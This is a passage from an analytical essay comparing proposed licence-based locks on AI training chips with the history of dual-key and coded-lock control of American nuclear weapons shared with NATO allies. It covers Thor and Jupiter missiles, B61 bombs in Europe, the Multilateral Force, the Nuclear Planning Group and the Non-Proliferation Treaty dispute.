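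The risk that a lock wrongly interrupts a job grows with the number of chips. If each chip renews its licence once a month and one renewal in 10,000 wrongly fails, a single chip will have a failure about once in 830 years. For a job on 10,000 chips, the chance of at least one failure in a given month is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Large training jobs usually keep all their chips in step, so one stopped chip can halt the rest until the operator replaces it and restarts from the last saved copy. Reducing the risk to 1% a month without spares would require a failure rate of about one renewal in a million.

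Spare chips are a much cheaper solution if the failures are independent. The job would lose one chip a month on average, and the chance of losing more than five in a month is about 0.06%. Operators keep spares anyway, because chips also break down for ordinary reasons. But spares don't help if the regulator's computers fail or a faulty update makes every chip reject its licence, because the spares would stop too. The most serious "always" failures for a chip lock are therefore the ones that affect all the chips at once.

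A reserve of licences would keep the chips running through such a failure, and Petrie recommends that each chip be able to store several. But each stored licence also delays any emergency halt by as long as it keeps the chip running. His sample licence lasts an A100 about eight days, so a chip with one licence in use and three in reserve could run through an outage of at least three weeks. If the regulator discovered a dangerous training run and stopped issuing licences, the same chip could keep running for 25 to 33 days.

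Protection against tampering raises the same difficulty. Petrie proposes that a chip compare several readings of its own usage, and that a mismatch trigger a destructive response, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. A stricter comparison would catch more cheating but also punish more owners for faulty sensors.

Unlike weapon designers, designers of chip locks can let the device fail partway. A chip with an expired licence could still run slowly or in small groups, as some proposals already allow. Hospitals and small businesses could keep working through an outage, while a training run that needs thousands of chips at full speed would stop. This considerably reduces the conflict for small users, but not for a company whose permitted work is a very large training run.

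### Would operators weaken the lock?

The Strategic Air Command controlled the settings of the Minuteman lock, so it had no need to pick or bypass it. Something similar could happen to a chip lock if the people who run it care mainly about keeping the chips busy. They would have strong reasons to, since at a rent of $2 an hour per chip, for example, 10,000 idle chips cost their owner $480,000 a day. After one or two expensive failures, owners would probably ask for longer licences, larger reserves, automatic renewal and an emergency code that overrides everything. Each request would sound reasonable, but if a regulator granted all of them, the lock might never stop anyone.

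An owner couldn't set the chip's code to zeros, because only the regulator can sign a licence. This separates the operator from the code, much as the modern Minuteman system does. Petrie would also keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions, because they might approve doubtful applications to avoid bad publicity. He wants outside auditors and researchers to test the design, since manufacturers have an incentive to keep costs low and avoid disturbing their customers.

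A regulator could also check much more than McNamara could. A chip can send a signed report showing which firmware it is running and whether it has used its licences, so an official would not have to rely on an operator's claim that the lock is active. The report would reveal an owner who had kept the old firmware, but only an audit of the regulator itself could reveal that it approved every request automatically.

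### Which error a treaty partner would fear more

If two states agreed to limit AI training, each would mainly fear the "never" error on the other's chips, a secret training run that gave the other a decisive lead. Each would fear the "always" error on its own chips, especially if a foreign official could cause it. Each would therefore want the other's chips to fail locked and its own to fail open, but a treaty would normally have to apply the same rule to both.

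Whether a partner fears cheating or a wrongful shutdown more depends on what the states use the chips for and how quickly cheating would bring an advantage. If a few weeks of prohibited training could change the balance of power, a partner would probably accept many wrongful shutdowns to prevent it. If the same chips ran banks, hospitals and power grids, and an extra month of training brought only a modest gain, the partner would worry more about a shutdown. That worry would be even greater if several states had to sign each licence, since any of them could cause a shutdown by refusing.

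One compromise would be to give each state a reserve of emergency licences for its own chips, to use if the joint system broke down, much as generals were given advance authority to use nuclear weapons. As with the generals, the reserve would help only if the state could use it without anyone's approval, and then nothing would physically prevent misuse.

Even a small reserve of emergency licences would permit a great deal of computation. If a state had one week of licences for 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could run about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Since each licence names a particular chip, the treaty could restrict the reserve to chips in hospitals and other essential services, which would be much harder to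 combine into one large training run.

Using the reserve might also alarm the other side. Arceneaux's warning about states that loosen control early in a crisis would apply here. A government that switched to emergency licences during a dispute could be protecting its hospitals or preparing to break the agreement. Its partner would have to guess which, possibly within days, and might unlock its own chips in response.

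## How dual-key control divided power over a weapon

The Thor missiles in Britain show how dual-key control worked in practice. Thor had a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from England but not from the United States. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had sixty of them, three at each of twenty sites, and withdrew the last in August 1963.

### The Thor agreement

The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) records the terms that Britain and the United States settled in Washington on 22 February. The United States supplied the missiles and trained British crews, and Britain took ownership of the missiles once those crews could operate them. The agreement did not count the warhead as part of the missile, and warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Launching was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", who would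 consider the circumstances at the time and Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

The Americans had insisted on mentioning Article 5. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, quote both drafts of that reference. The American draft spelled out the duty to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all, while the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, only referred to it in his. President Eisenhower's advisers told him to accept Macmillan's wording. Neither version obliged either government to agree to a launch. Macmillan also removed a provision that would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, so either side could leave after five years by giving six months' notice.

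The agreement does not mention keys, although negotiators had described a dual-key system in a draft technical agreement a few weeks earlier. The Labour opposition was attacking Macmillan's government for knowing so little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having so little control over them, so British officials had asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles at American bases.

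### What each key did

At first the two governments planned to store the warheads away from the missiles. Preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk, or 24 hours if at the four main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut preparation time to 15 minutes.

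This left one key as the only real American control over a warhead on a British missile. An official warned Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, that if holding a key amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim exclusive custody too, because it held the other key.

A launch would have gone roughly as follows, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*:

1. The prime minister's order reached the British crew through RAF Bomber Command. The president's order reached an American authentication officer at the same site through the US Air Force's 7th Air Division.
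2. The British launch control officer turned his key to "START", which began an automatic countdown.
3. The equipment ran its checks, the shelter rolled back and the missile rose upright.
4. Pumps filled the missile with fuel and liquid oxygen.
5. The missile switched to its own power, and the American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", which armed the warhead.
6. The engine started.

One launch officer remembered the sequence differently and said the keys turned only in the last phase. Newspapers in London and Paris printed photographs of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, next to a picture of the switch. Time magazine reported that the pictures were meant to reassure people.

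If the British officer had refused to turn his key, the countdown would not have begun and the missile would have stayed in its shelter. If the American officer had refused, the countdown could have continued only until the missile was upright and fully fuelled. The crew could have held it in that state only briefly because of the liquid oxygen on board. A refusal would have had the same effect whether it came from a government or from one officer who disobeyed a valid order.

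The keys divided the decision to fire between Britain and the United States, but not the decision to prepare for firing. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross of Bomber Command raised his force's alert level, and 59 of the 60 Thor missiles were soon within 15 minutes of launch. Twigge and Scott believe he did this without consulting the Americans, although the American officers at the sites would have noticed. A Soviet observer might well have thought the higher alert was a joint decision.

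### Jupiters, strike aircraft and the National Guard

Italy had thirty Jupiter missiles and Turkey had fifteen, with crews from the host country, as with Thor. Britain had insisted that its Thor missiles stay outside NATO's command, so the British and American governments each sent orders to their own officer. The Jupiters instead came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general who needed the consent of both the United States and the host to launch. An American officer at the launch position also wore the keys. The United States could therefore stop a launch through the president, the NATO commander or the key-holder. The host government could withhold its consent or tell its crew not to act.

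The Thor missiles never had permissive action links. Wiesner's plan of May 1962 had covered weapons for British forces in Britain, but in July the British government decided to retire the missiles, which probably made the locks seem pointless.

Allied strike aircraft had no second key. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) report in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* that at least one American custodian had to be with each weapon at all times, even after crews had loaded it. The United States could block a weapon's use by having the custodian refuse to hand it over and, once the locks were installed, by withholding the code. The host country could block its use by keeping its pilots on the ground.

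The American veto also ends sooner with an aircraft than it did with a Thor missile. The American officer beside a Thor could stop the launch until shortly before the engine started. Once custodians unlock a bomb and hand it to an allied squadron, the pilot has full control of it until he drops it. A commander can order him back by radio, but the recall works only if he obeys.

In 1959 the US Department of Defense considered supplying nuclear weapons for RAF air defence that crews might have to fire before the president could authorize a transfer to Britain. The secretary of defense proposed "control without physical custody", under which the president would authorize British forces to fire the weapons in defence of Britain, but the United States would never formally transfer them. The proposal came close to giving up the US veto in order to keep the weapons ready.

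American law restricted who could have custody of nuclear warheads even within the United States. In January 1969, state National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defence sites in the continental United States. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the guardsmen could not have custody of the warheads on their missiles because they were not employees of the Department of Defense. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. This put the guardsmen in much the same position as an Italian missile crew, even though they were American citizens under an American-led command.

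### What the stockpile agreements contained

Three layers of agreement govern American nuclear weapons on allied soil. The first is an agreement on atomic cooperation, which lets the United States and the host country exchange secret nuclear information and train to use the weapons, but does not permit storage. Alberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, counts at least a dozen such agreements, all from 1957 to 1962, and notes that they have to go before Congress.

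For storage, the host ally also needs a stockpile agreement. It covers:

- how weapons enter the country and where they are stored;
- who has custody of them, and who guards them;
- safety rules;
- the conditions for releasing them to the ally's forces;
- construction standards for the storage sites, and how the two governments share the cost.

The third layer is a technical agreement between the two countries' armed services, with detailed instructions for carrying out the stockpile agreement. These documents are highly classified, but some of their code names are known, such as Pine Cone for Belgium and Toolchest for Germany.

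Some arrangements involved a third government. Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands signed agreements to keep American weapons in West Germany for their forces stationed there. The United States owned the weapons, one of these four countries would have fired them, and West Germany provided the territory. According to Kristensen and colleagues, NATO's later consultation rules gave "special weight" to the views of the countries that supplied the warhead, the aircraft or missile, and the territory.

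### The bombs in Europe today

The only American nuclear weapons left in Europe are air-dropped B61 bombs. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons there in 1971 and 480 in 2000. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 100 remained. The estimates below are also theirs, and the aircraft come from Alberque's 2026 list.

| Base | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Aircraft based there for the mission |
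|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | None |
| RAF Lakenheath, Britain | No estimate | American F-15Es and F-35As |

Lakenheath is the least certain entry. Alberque writes that the United States moved B61s there in July 2023. Kristensen and colleagues, who published later that year, had seen only signs that the air force was preparing the base to store bombs. In June 2026, the *Financial Times* included Britain among the countries where the bombs are stored.

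The bombs are stored in vaults that sink into the floors of aircraft shelters, with up to four bombs in each vault. At the four bases where allied pilots would fly the mission, an American squadron of specialists looks after the bombs and would hand them over if ordered. American personnel also open the coded locks. Chatham House's *Appendix II*, part of a paper on cyber risks to NATO's nuclear weapons, calls this arrangement "dual key", but the only lock it describes is the American one. The ally controls only its aircraft, pilots and base.

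In its May 2026 account, NATO states that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, the alliance's senior body for consultation and decisions on nuclear matters. In a 2022 factsheet, NATO said that any nuclear mission required explicit approval from the group and authorization from both the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues could not see why the prime minister would have to authorize the use of American bombs, and the 2026 account does not repeat the requirement.

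No part of the bomb depends on the group's approval, so the group could not physically stop the United States from acting without it. In 1962, NATO members accepted that consultation in a crisis would probably be "extremely limited", and the United States promised to consult them if time allowed. Chatham House cites an estimate that a request and its approval would take 24 hours.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

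In 2025 Britain decided to buy twelve F-35A aircraft for the NATO mission. The F-35A is the only version of the F-35 that can carry a B61 bomb internally, which preserves the aircraft's stealth. The aircraft will be based at RAF Marham in Norfolk, and Alberque presumes they would collect their bombs from Lakenheath. Britain will then have submarines whose missiles it can fire on its own decision and aircraft whose bombs it can use only if the US president releases them.

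On 2 June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had begun talks with its allies about placing nuclear weapons in more European countries. One of the newspaper's sources said no agreement was imminent. Alberque thinks new storage sites are highly unlikely for now because each new host would need the first two layers of agreement. Instead, he expects NATO to certify more allied F-35As to carry the bombs, which he believes would require at most a new agreement between air forces.

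By his count, the countries that now store bombs, including Britain, have or have ordered 213 suitable F-35As, and certifying everyone else's would bring the total to between 600 and 650. But he counts Belgium in both groups. Counting it once gives a total of between 568 and 604, still well over twice the 213. An ally that joined in this way would have the aircraft but no bombs on its soil in peacetime. It could refuse to fly, but it would have no say over bombs that other countries' aircraft carried.

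Alberque also expects plans for scattering aircraft among many more airfields in a crisis, because Russia could now destroy all the bombs in Europe by striking seven bases. Scattered bombs would leave their vaults and might go to countries that had never hosted them. The coded locks would then matter more, for the same reason commanders came to like them during the Cold War.

### Whom each arrangement bound

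| Arrangement | Who held the warhead | Who held the carrier | Key or code | US veto | Host's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | United States | Britain | One key each, no coded lock | Withhold its key | Withhold its key |
| Jupiter in Italy and Turkey | United States | Host's crews | Keys with an American officer | Withhold the keys or the order | Refuse consent or withdraw the crew |
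| Allied strike aircraft before coded locks | United States, through a few custodians | Host | None | Refuse to hand over the weapon | Keep the aircraft on the ground |
| Allied aircraft with B61s today | United States, in vaults | Host | American code | Withhold the weapon and the code | Keep the aircraft on the ground or close the base |
| American aircraft with B61s at Aviano | United States | United States | American code | Give no order | Obstruct the base |
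| American weapons at home or at sea | United States | United States | American controls only | Give no order | None |

Every ally in the first four rows could stop a particular weapon from being fired, but none could fire one alone, because both governments had to agree. Macmillan told Parliament in April 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control" of the missiles, and denied that the president alone would decide on a launch. He did not explain that Britain would also have only negative control. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister who ended the deployment, did not count Thor as part of Britain's "independent contribution to the deterrent".

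A veto can still be useful in diplomacy. During the Cuban crisis, Macmillan offered to immobilize the Thor missiles under United Nations supervision if that would help the Soviet leadership save face, but Kennedy showed no interest. Britain could realistically make this offer because a missile that needs two keys is useless once either party withdraws. The two-key requirement also meant that Macmillan could not have threatened to fire the missiles on his own.

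The keys also did not restrict either government's use of its other weapons. In October 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, while Britain's key controlled sixty missiles, equal to about 1% of that number. A British refusal would not have kept the United States out of a nuclear war. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned that month that Kennedy's promise to tell Macmillan before taking drastic action "does not mean that we shall be consulted".

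*A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) examines the Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958, which set out how the British and American governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces with American warheads. Later presidents and prime ministers renewed it. The agreement covered far more weapons than the Thor keys did, including American bombers at British airfields. But it was only a procedure for consultation, and nothing physical would have stopped a president who ignored it.

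Despite the American key, Britain could still use nuclear weapons without American consent, because the RAF's bombers also carried British bombs. Dual-key control restrained Italy and Turkey much more, since they had no other nuclear weapons. Coded locks were even more one-sided, because they put no limit on the American president.

Outsiders could photograph Thor's dual-key switch, but a host's veto is harder to judge when no device backs it. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, claimed in 2023 to have a veto over the nuclear weapons that Russia said it had placed in his country. Kristensen and colleagues could not establish how much influence he had, though they thought it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch the weapons independently.

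### Could the host seize the second key?

At a Thor site, one American took part in the launch procedure, and the people around him were nearly all British. The American veto depended on that officer keeping hold of his key. Twigge and Scott therefore find it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, but "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed the missiles themselves in a crisis. They found no sign that any crew considered doing so.

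The lock was not very strong. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. The crews worked beside the equipment every day, so they could invent such methods much more safely than a thief could.

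The key switch was on the control board, and the warhead had no coded lock of its own. The key therefore protected against an unauthorized launch, but it would have done little to stop someone who removed the warhead and had time to work on it.

A code held elsewhere is much harder to seize than a key. Soldiers who overran a site could take a key from an officer's neck within minutes, but they would gain nothing by capturing custodians who did not know the code. The key restrained a host government mainly through politics, because to take it the host would have had to attack an American officer and break openly with its most powerful ally. That might well deter a stable government that expected to need the alliance the next year. It would be much less likely to deter the leaders of a coup, whom Holifield had worried about.

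American bombs were in Turkey during crises in July 1974 and July 2016. In 2016 the Turkish commander of Incirlik was reportedly involved in a failed coup, and the authorities cut the base's electricity to hinder the plotters. Chatham House reports that the bombs' storage system ran on back-up power for five days. Nobody is known to have tried to take a bomb, but the episode showed how much the host controls even without a key. Under the sharing agreements, it guards the perimeter and controls access to the storage sites. A 2008 US Air Force review had already found that most of the European sites needed more resources to meet American security standards.

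Chatham House concludes that a host could in practice prevent the use of bombs stored on its soil, and that the more worrying possibility is a host using them without American consent. The first judgement is convincing, since the host controls the runway that aircraft need. The second depends on the coded lock. A government that seized Incirlik today would have the bombs but not the codes, and no aircraft at the base equipped to drop them, though it could probably stop the Americans from flying the bombs out. The lock would preserve the American veto over their use for as long as it held, but the Americans would already have lost custody, just as a foreign key-holder would lose custody of chips in a data centre that the host government had occupied.

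## Why allies accepted weapons they could not use alone

A government that hosted American nuclear weapons made its bases likely targets and had to provide aircraft, crews and guards for weapons it could fire only with American consent. According to a 1961 American embassy report cited in *A nuclear education* (Sayle, 2020), hosts felt compelled to assign their "most qualified personnel" to nuclear work. There are five main explanations for why governments agreed to this, and each predicts something different about who would host the weapons and what they would ask for.

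| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on American protection | The most exposed allies accept, and ask for proof that the United States would really defend them | An exposed ally refuses and keeps its protection |
| A voice in planning | Hosts ask for consultation or a veto | Allies without weapons on their soil get the same voice |
| Status in the alliance | Allies want a visible role even when the threat seems low | Hosts show no interest in rank or committee seats |
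| Lower cost than a national bomb | Hosts are states that might otherwise have built a bomb | Hosts never wanted one |
| American pressure against proliferation | Washington presses the likeliest bomb-builders hardest | Allies join without pressure |

Leaders rarely gave a single clear motive. Hughes (1963), a US State Department intelligence official, collected statements from leaders of six allies in *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries*. He warned that a demand for "control" of nuclear weapons might really be a demand for a voice in strategy, and that seemingly firm positions often changed when there was an actual proposal.

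### What West Germany asked for

According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments of the 1950s did not object to storing American weapons or even ask when or how the United States might use them. Fear of Soviet military power was then at its height, so their acceptance fits the dependence explanation well.

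German leaders demanded more in the early 1960s but did not ask for warheads they could fire alone. Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, said in February 1961 that West Germany needed its own aircraft and missiles but was "absolutely satisfied" for the warheads to stay in American custody. In April 1962 he wrote that each host country should know what nuclear weapons were on its soil and have a guarantee that nobody would remove them without its approval. He was evidently less worried about American control than about losing the weapons.

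Chancellor Konrad Adenauer worried that permission to use nuclear weapons would come too late. In November 1961 he reportedly said that NATO should be able to order their use without the US president's prior approval, because there might be only an hour to decide and the president might be out of reach. Weapons locked with an American-held code could not meet that demand. But in April of that year, Adenauer had attached little importance to who controlled the weapons, as long as the alliance could be sure that it would have them and that they would be used if necessary.

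Status was also a reason to accept the weapons. Strauss argued that NATO should not have first-class and second-class members. In April 1963, Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder reportedly told an American diplomat that without a shared nuclear force, Germany would eventually seek equal status with Britain and France.

The United States pressed West Germany not to act on such ambitions. In 1954 West Germany had promised not to produce nuclear weapons. Kennedy once said privately that he would consider "hauling out" American forces from Western Europe if Bonn broke that promise, according to History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*. The threat was serious only because West Germany depended heavily on those forces. In 1962 Strauss reportedly said that domestic pressure for a German bomb would become overwhelming only if the United States seemed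 to be leaving Europe.

Hughes (1966), in *The Special Committee*, thought it very unlikely that West Germany would build a bomb in any foreseeable circumstances. Building one would have provoked strong reactions from its Western allies as well as the Soviet Union and, in the long run, seriously weakened German security. The main drawback would have been the damage to the country's alliances, so in this case the reason not to build a bomb was largely West Germany's dependence on its allies.

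### Italy, Turkey and the Netherlands

Italy also became more demanding. By 1961 its government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. It already had this for the Jupiter missiles, which could be used only with the consent of both governments. Washington instructed its embassy in Rome to discourage the Italians, apparently from writing the same formula into the agreement on other weapons, and to refer back any Italian proposal for a separate understanding. General Norstad was more flexible. According to an embassy cable, he was willing to accept a "consent for use" agreement and to give Italy a rough idea of how many weapons it would receive. The two governments had drawn up a consent agreement by January 1962.

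These negotiations suggest that hosts wanted a voice, but status probably mattered at least as much to Italy. Samofatov argues in *Italy in the European Security System during the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Jupiters significantly raised Italy's international standing until the United States removed them in April 1963. Hughes concluded in 1966 that Italy wanted to join any new nuclear body mainly to secure its place in important NATO organizations, and felt no real need for a larger nuclear role.

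The Dutch don't seem to have wanted their own bomb or a larger share of control. With one minor exception, the Dutch leaders whose statements Hughes collected in 1963 said they were satisfied with the existing arrangements. Like the Belgians, they supported proposals for nuclear sharing for other reasons. Belgian leaders thought a shared force would discourage a German national bomb and hold the alliance together. The cost explanation doesn't fit either country, since there is no sign that hosting American weapons saved either one from paying for its own.

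Turkey's motives are the hardest to judge because Hughes found no authoritative Turkish statement on the subject. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and accepted fifteen Jupiters, as the dependence explanation predicts, but this doesn't show what its leaders were thinking. Turkey still stores American bombs at Incirlik, although no aircraft based there can deliver them. Any benefit to Turkey today must therefore come largely from the bombs' presence or from its standing in the alliance.

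### Why Norway and Denmark refused

In the late 1950s NATO planned nuclear storage sites in Norway and Denmark, but neither country accepted the weapons in peacetime. By 1963 both governments had flatly and consistently opposed any share of nuclear control. Norway was at least as exposed as Italy, since it had a land border with the Soviet Union. Both countries still stayed in NATO and under American protection. Dependence on the United States can explain why an ally accepted American conditions, but not why the Netherlands became a host and Norway did not.

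In *NATO Nuclear Burden-Sharing Post-Crimea*, Bell (2021) examined why some allies took part in the nuclear mission after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and others did not. He compared eleven allies that had suitable aircraft and could take part. He counted Belgium, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as participants, and Canada, Denmark, Norway, Portugal and Spain as non-participants. He weighed two considerations against joining (extra cost and domestic opposition) and three that might favour it (the Russian threat, relations with the United States, and rank within NATO).

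Domestic opposition to nuclear weapons was high in both Norway and the Netherlands, so it doesn't by itself explain why only the Netherlands took part. Bell found that all the participants except Turkey highly valued their rank in NATO and balanced their dependence on the United States with strong roles in the European Union. The extra cost of taking part was low compared with their defence budgets. It was high for Norway and Denmark, which also had close bilateral ties with the United States and other ways to gain standing in the alliance. Most of the participants did not regard Russia as an especially severe threat.

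Bell also found that neither the United States nor NATO had pressed any participant except Germany to join. Most senior American security officials apparently could not name the countries that took part. This is good evidence that American officials did not treat participation as a test of loyalty, but Bell relied heavily on interviews with American and NATO officials, who might be reluctant to call their own requests pressure. Bell had been the US defence secretary's senior civilian representative in Europe until 2017. His findings also concern countries deciding whether to continue or join an established mission, so they can only suggest why the first hosts agreed in the 1950s.

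### The locks came after the weapons

The first hosts accepted the weapons before permissive action links existed, so the locks could not have affected their decision. *Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, by Degtyarev and Semenov, describes how the United States resumed sending weapons to allies once it had fitted the locks, so some hosts received weapons that were already locked.

The planning documents of 1962 contain little evidence that Washington asked for the hosts' consent to the locks. The White House ordered consultation on political problems, but between two American departments. That September, Lemnitzer described planned briefings for NATO's council and selected officials in the main allied capitals. The topics included weapon safety and command and control, so American officers may have mentioned the locks. But the Joint Chiefs were to review the briefings to keep out sensitive operational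 information, and even if officers did mention the locks, that would not show that they asked for permission.

No host is known to have objected to the locks. Hughes summarized the complaints of six allies a year after Kennedy's order, and the locks were not among them. Some leaders may have known little about them. Those who did know would have found it awkward to object, because the United States owned the warheads and the locks took away no right the hosts had. An ally that complained would have seemed to want the option of using the weapons without permission. It also helped that American forces in Europe were to have the same locks.

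The hosts' acceptance of the locks is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. They did not choose locked weapons over unlocked ones, and most of them probably never had that choice.

### The Multilateral Force

In December 1960, the United States publicly proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that NATO countries would own together and crew with sailors from several nations. The first version used submarines, and later ones used surface ships. The plan went further than dual-key control, in which each ally shared control only of the weapons assigned to its own forces.

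The United States would have kept a veto, so the fleet could not have fired without the president's approval. The rules for the other members were never settled. Italy had proposed that allies decide on the use of nuclear weapons by majority vote, with an American veto. Under that rule, a majority could have overruled West Germany's objection to a launch. If every member had to agree, West Germany could also have blocked a launch, but neither rule would have let it order one alone.

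West Germany was interested in the Multilateral Force (MLF) for several reasons. American weapons on its soil already gave it some say over short-range nuclear weapons, which would have devastated Germany if the two sides had used them there. The MLF would have given it a part in decisions about long-range missiles that could strike the Soviet Union. German officials also wanted a visible nuclear role, which Britain and France already had, and another tie to the United States. Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder said the government favoured the force mainly for "political-psychological" reasons.

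These hopes had little support elsewhere. Several smaller allies mainly wanted to manage German ambitions and did not want a nuclear role of their own. France strongly opposed the plan. Britain was unenthusiastic and proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which was also never created. The Soviet Union objected that crews from countries without nuclear weapons would have direct access to them. By the mid-1960s, the British and other European governments feared that a shared force would prevent a treaty with Moscow to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

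American law also stood in the way, because it prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries and Congress was unlikely to change it. According to an official history in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, an American told Schröder and the German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, that he saw no sense in holding out for a "hardware" solution, meaning shared ownership of the weapons. On 18 October 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to give up the plan by offering the Soviet Union treaty language that ruled out shared ownership, and to tell West Germany and the other allies afterwards.

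Degtyarev and Semenov regard the MLF as political cover for the more practical work of training allied crews and supplying aircraft and missiles. That work did continue while the diplomats argued. But the United States assigned a senior ambassador to win support for the MLF and kept the option open until 1966, which suggests that the proposal was more than cover.

### What the Nuclear Planning Group offered

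Washington's alternative was to give allies more information and a part in planning. In the 1950s American officials had told them little about the weapons in NATO's war plans, and even senior Germans were unsure who could authorize the use of those weapons. According to Sayle's notes, West Germany's top general, Adolf Heusinger, said in 1960 that NATO's commander in Europe needed the unanimous approval of the allies. Strauss thought the American president's authority would also be enough, and admitted that the alliance had deliberately left the question "somewhat vague".

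On 31 May 1965 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, proposed that four or five defence ministers study how allies could take more part in planning for the use of nuclear forces, including America's long-range ones. They would also study communications for consultation between governments in a crisis. McNamara had not told the other governments in advance. The proposal led to a temporary Special Committee, whose five-member working group did the important work, and then to the permanent Nuclear Planning Group. Seven countries attended the group's first meeting on 7 April 1967.

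Hughes had predicted in September 1966 that a permanent group might satisfy West Germany by giving its ministers a greater sense of taking part in nuclear policy and the status they wanted as members of NATO's only formal "inner circle". German demands for hardware had already become less urgent since the spring of 1965, partly because the committee was working well and partly because war seemed less likely. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 without getting a share in any missile fleet, which suggests that Hughes was broadly right.

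The group's early membership also tests the idea that allies hosted weapons to gain a voice. A memorandum in the National Security Archive's *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* lists the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy as permanent members. Greece, Belgium and Denmark then held the three rotating seats, and Denmark took part in the discussions even though it had refused the weapons. Since 1979 every ally except France has belonged to the group, so a country does not need to host weapons to have a seat.

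A seat did not give an ally a veto, or even a firm promise of consultation before the weapons were used. Britain already had stronger assurances in written understandings with the United States. The National Security Archive found that the two governments kept these strictly secret so that other European allies would not press for the same. The Americans also preferred loose wording that preserved their "freedom of action". Washington was willing to include more allies in its planning than it would give commitments about the decision to use the weapons.

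### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which helped to end the MLF, opened for signature in 1968. Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to anyone "directly, or indirectly". Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving them or control over them. The dispute is about whether American bombs for allied aircraft break these rules.

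The United States reads the Non-Proliferation Treaty as covering nuclear warheads and control over them, but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. Allies may therefore own nuclear-capable aircraft, discuss nuclear plans and host American weapons, as long as the United States retains control. The State Department's *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967) assured allies that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not what is permitted", so anything it did not forbid would remain lawful.

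Allies still worried about the word "indirectly". According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the treaty already prohibited transfers to alliances, so the Soviet Union might argue that the extra word applied to consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group. William Foster, the chief American arms control negotiator, replied that he and Rusk had told the Soviets that consultation was a matter between allies. That answer left open how far consultation could go before it became shared control.

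In a war, the United States might hand the bombs to allied pilots, which looks much more like a transfer. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, argued in 1966 that the treaty's purpose was to prevent nuclear war. Once a general war had begun, he said, the treaty would no longer apply, and a nuclear power could give weapons to an ally.

Russia now argues that the arrangement violates both articles because allies have indirect control of the weapons in peacetime and would gain direct control in a war. It has said so openly only since 2014, although other countries had raised concerns by 1985. Russia also argues that the arrangement is not lawful just because it is old, and that a private understanding between Moscow and Washington could not bind the treaty's more than 180 other members. China, Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 countries, have also called the practice incompatible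 with the treaty.

The United States and Russia disagree about what the Soviet Union accepted in the 1960s. American officials say it explicitly agreed to their reading of the treaty. Degtyarev and Semenov, who are Russian, find that it only tacitly agreed not to challenge that reading in public. By their account, an American negotiator told a Soviet diplomat on 9 September 1966 that the United States would reject any treaty that changed its existing deployments or banned nuclear consultation in NATO. Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then agreed that the treaty would not prohibit existing arrangements within alliances. But in May 1967 a Soviet negotiator said his government was not bound by "unilateral interpretations", and the two sides never formally defined "control".

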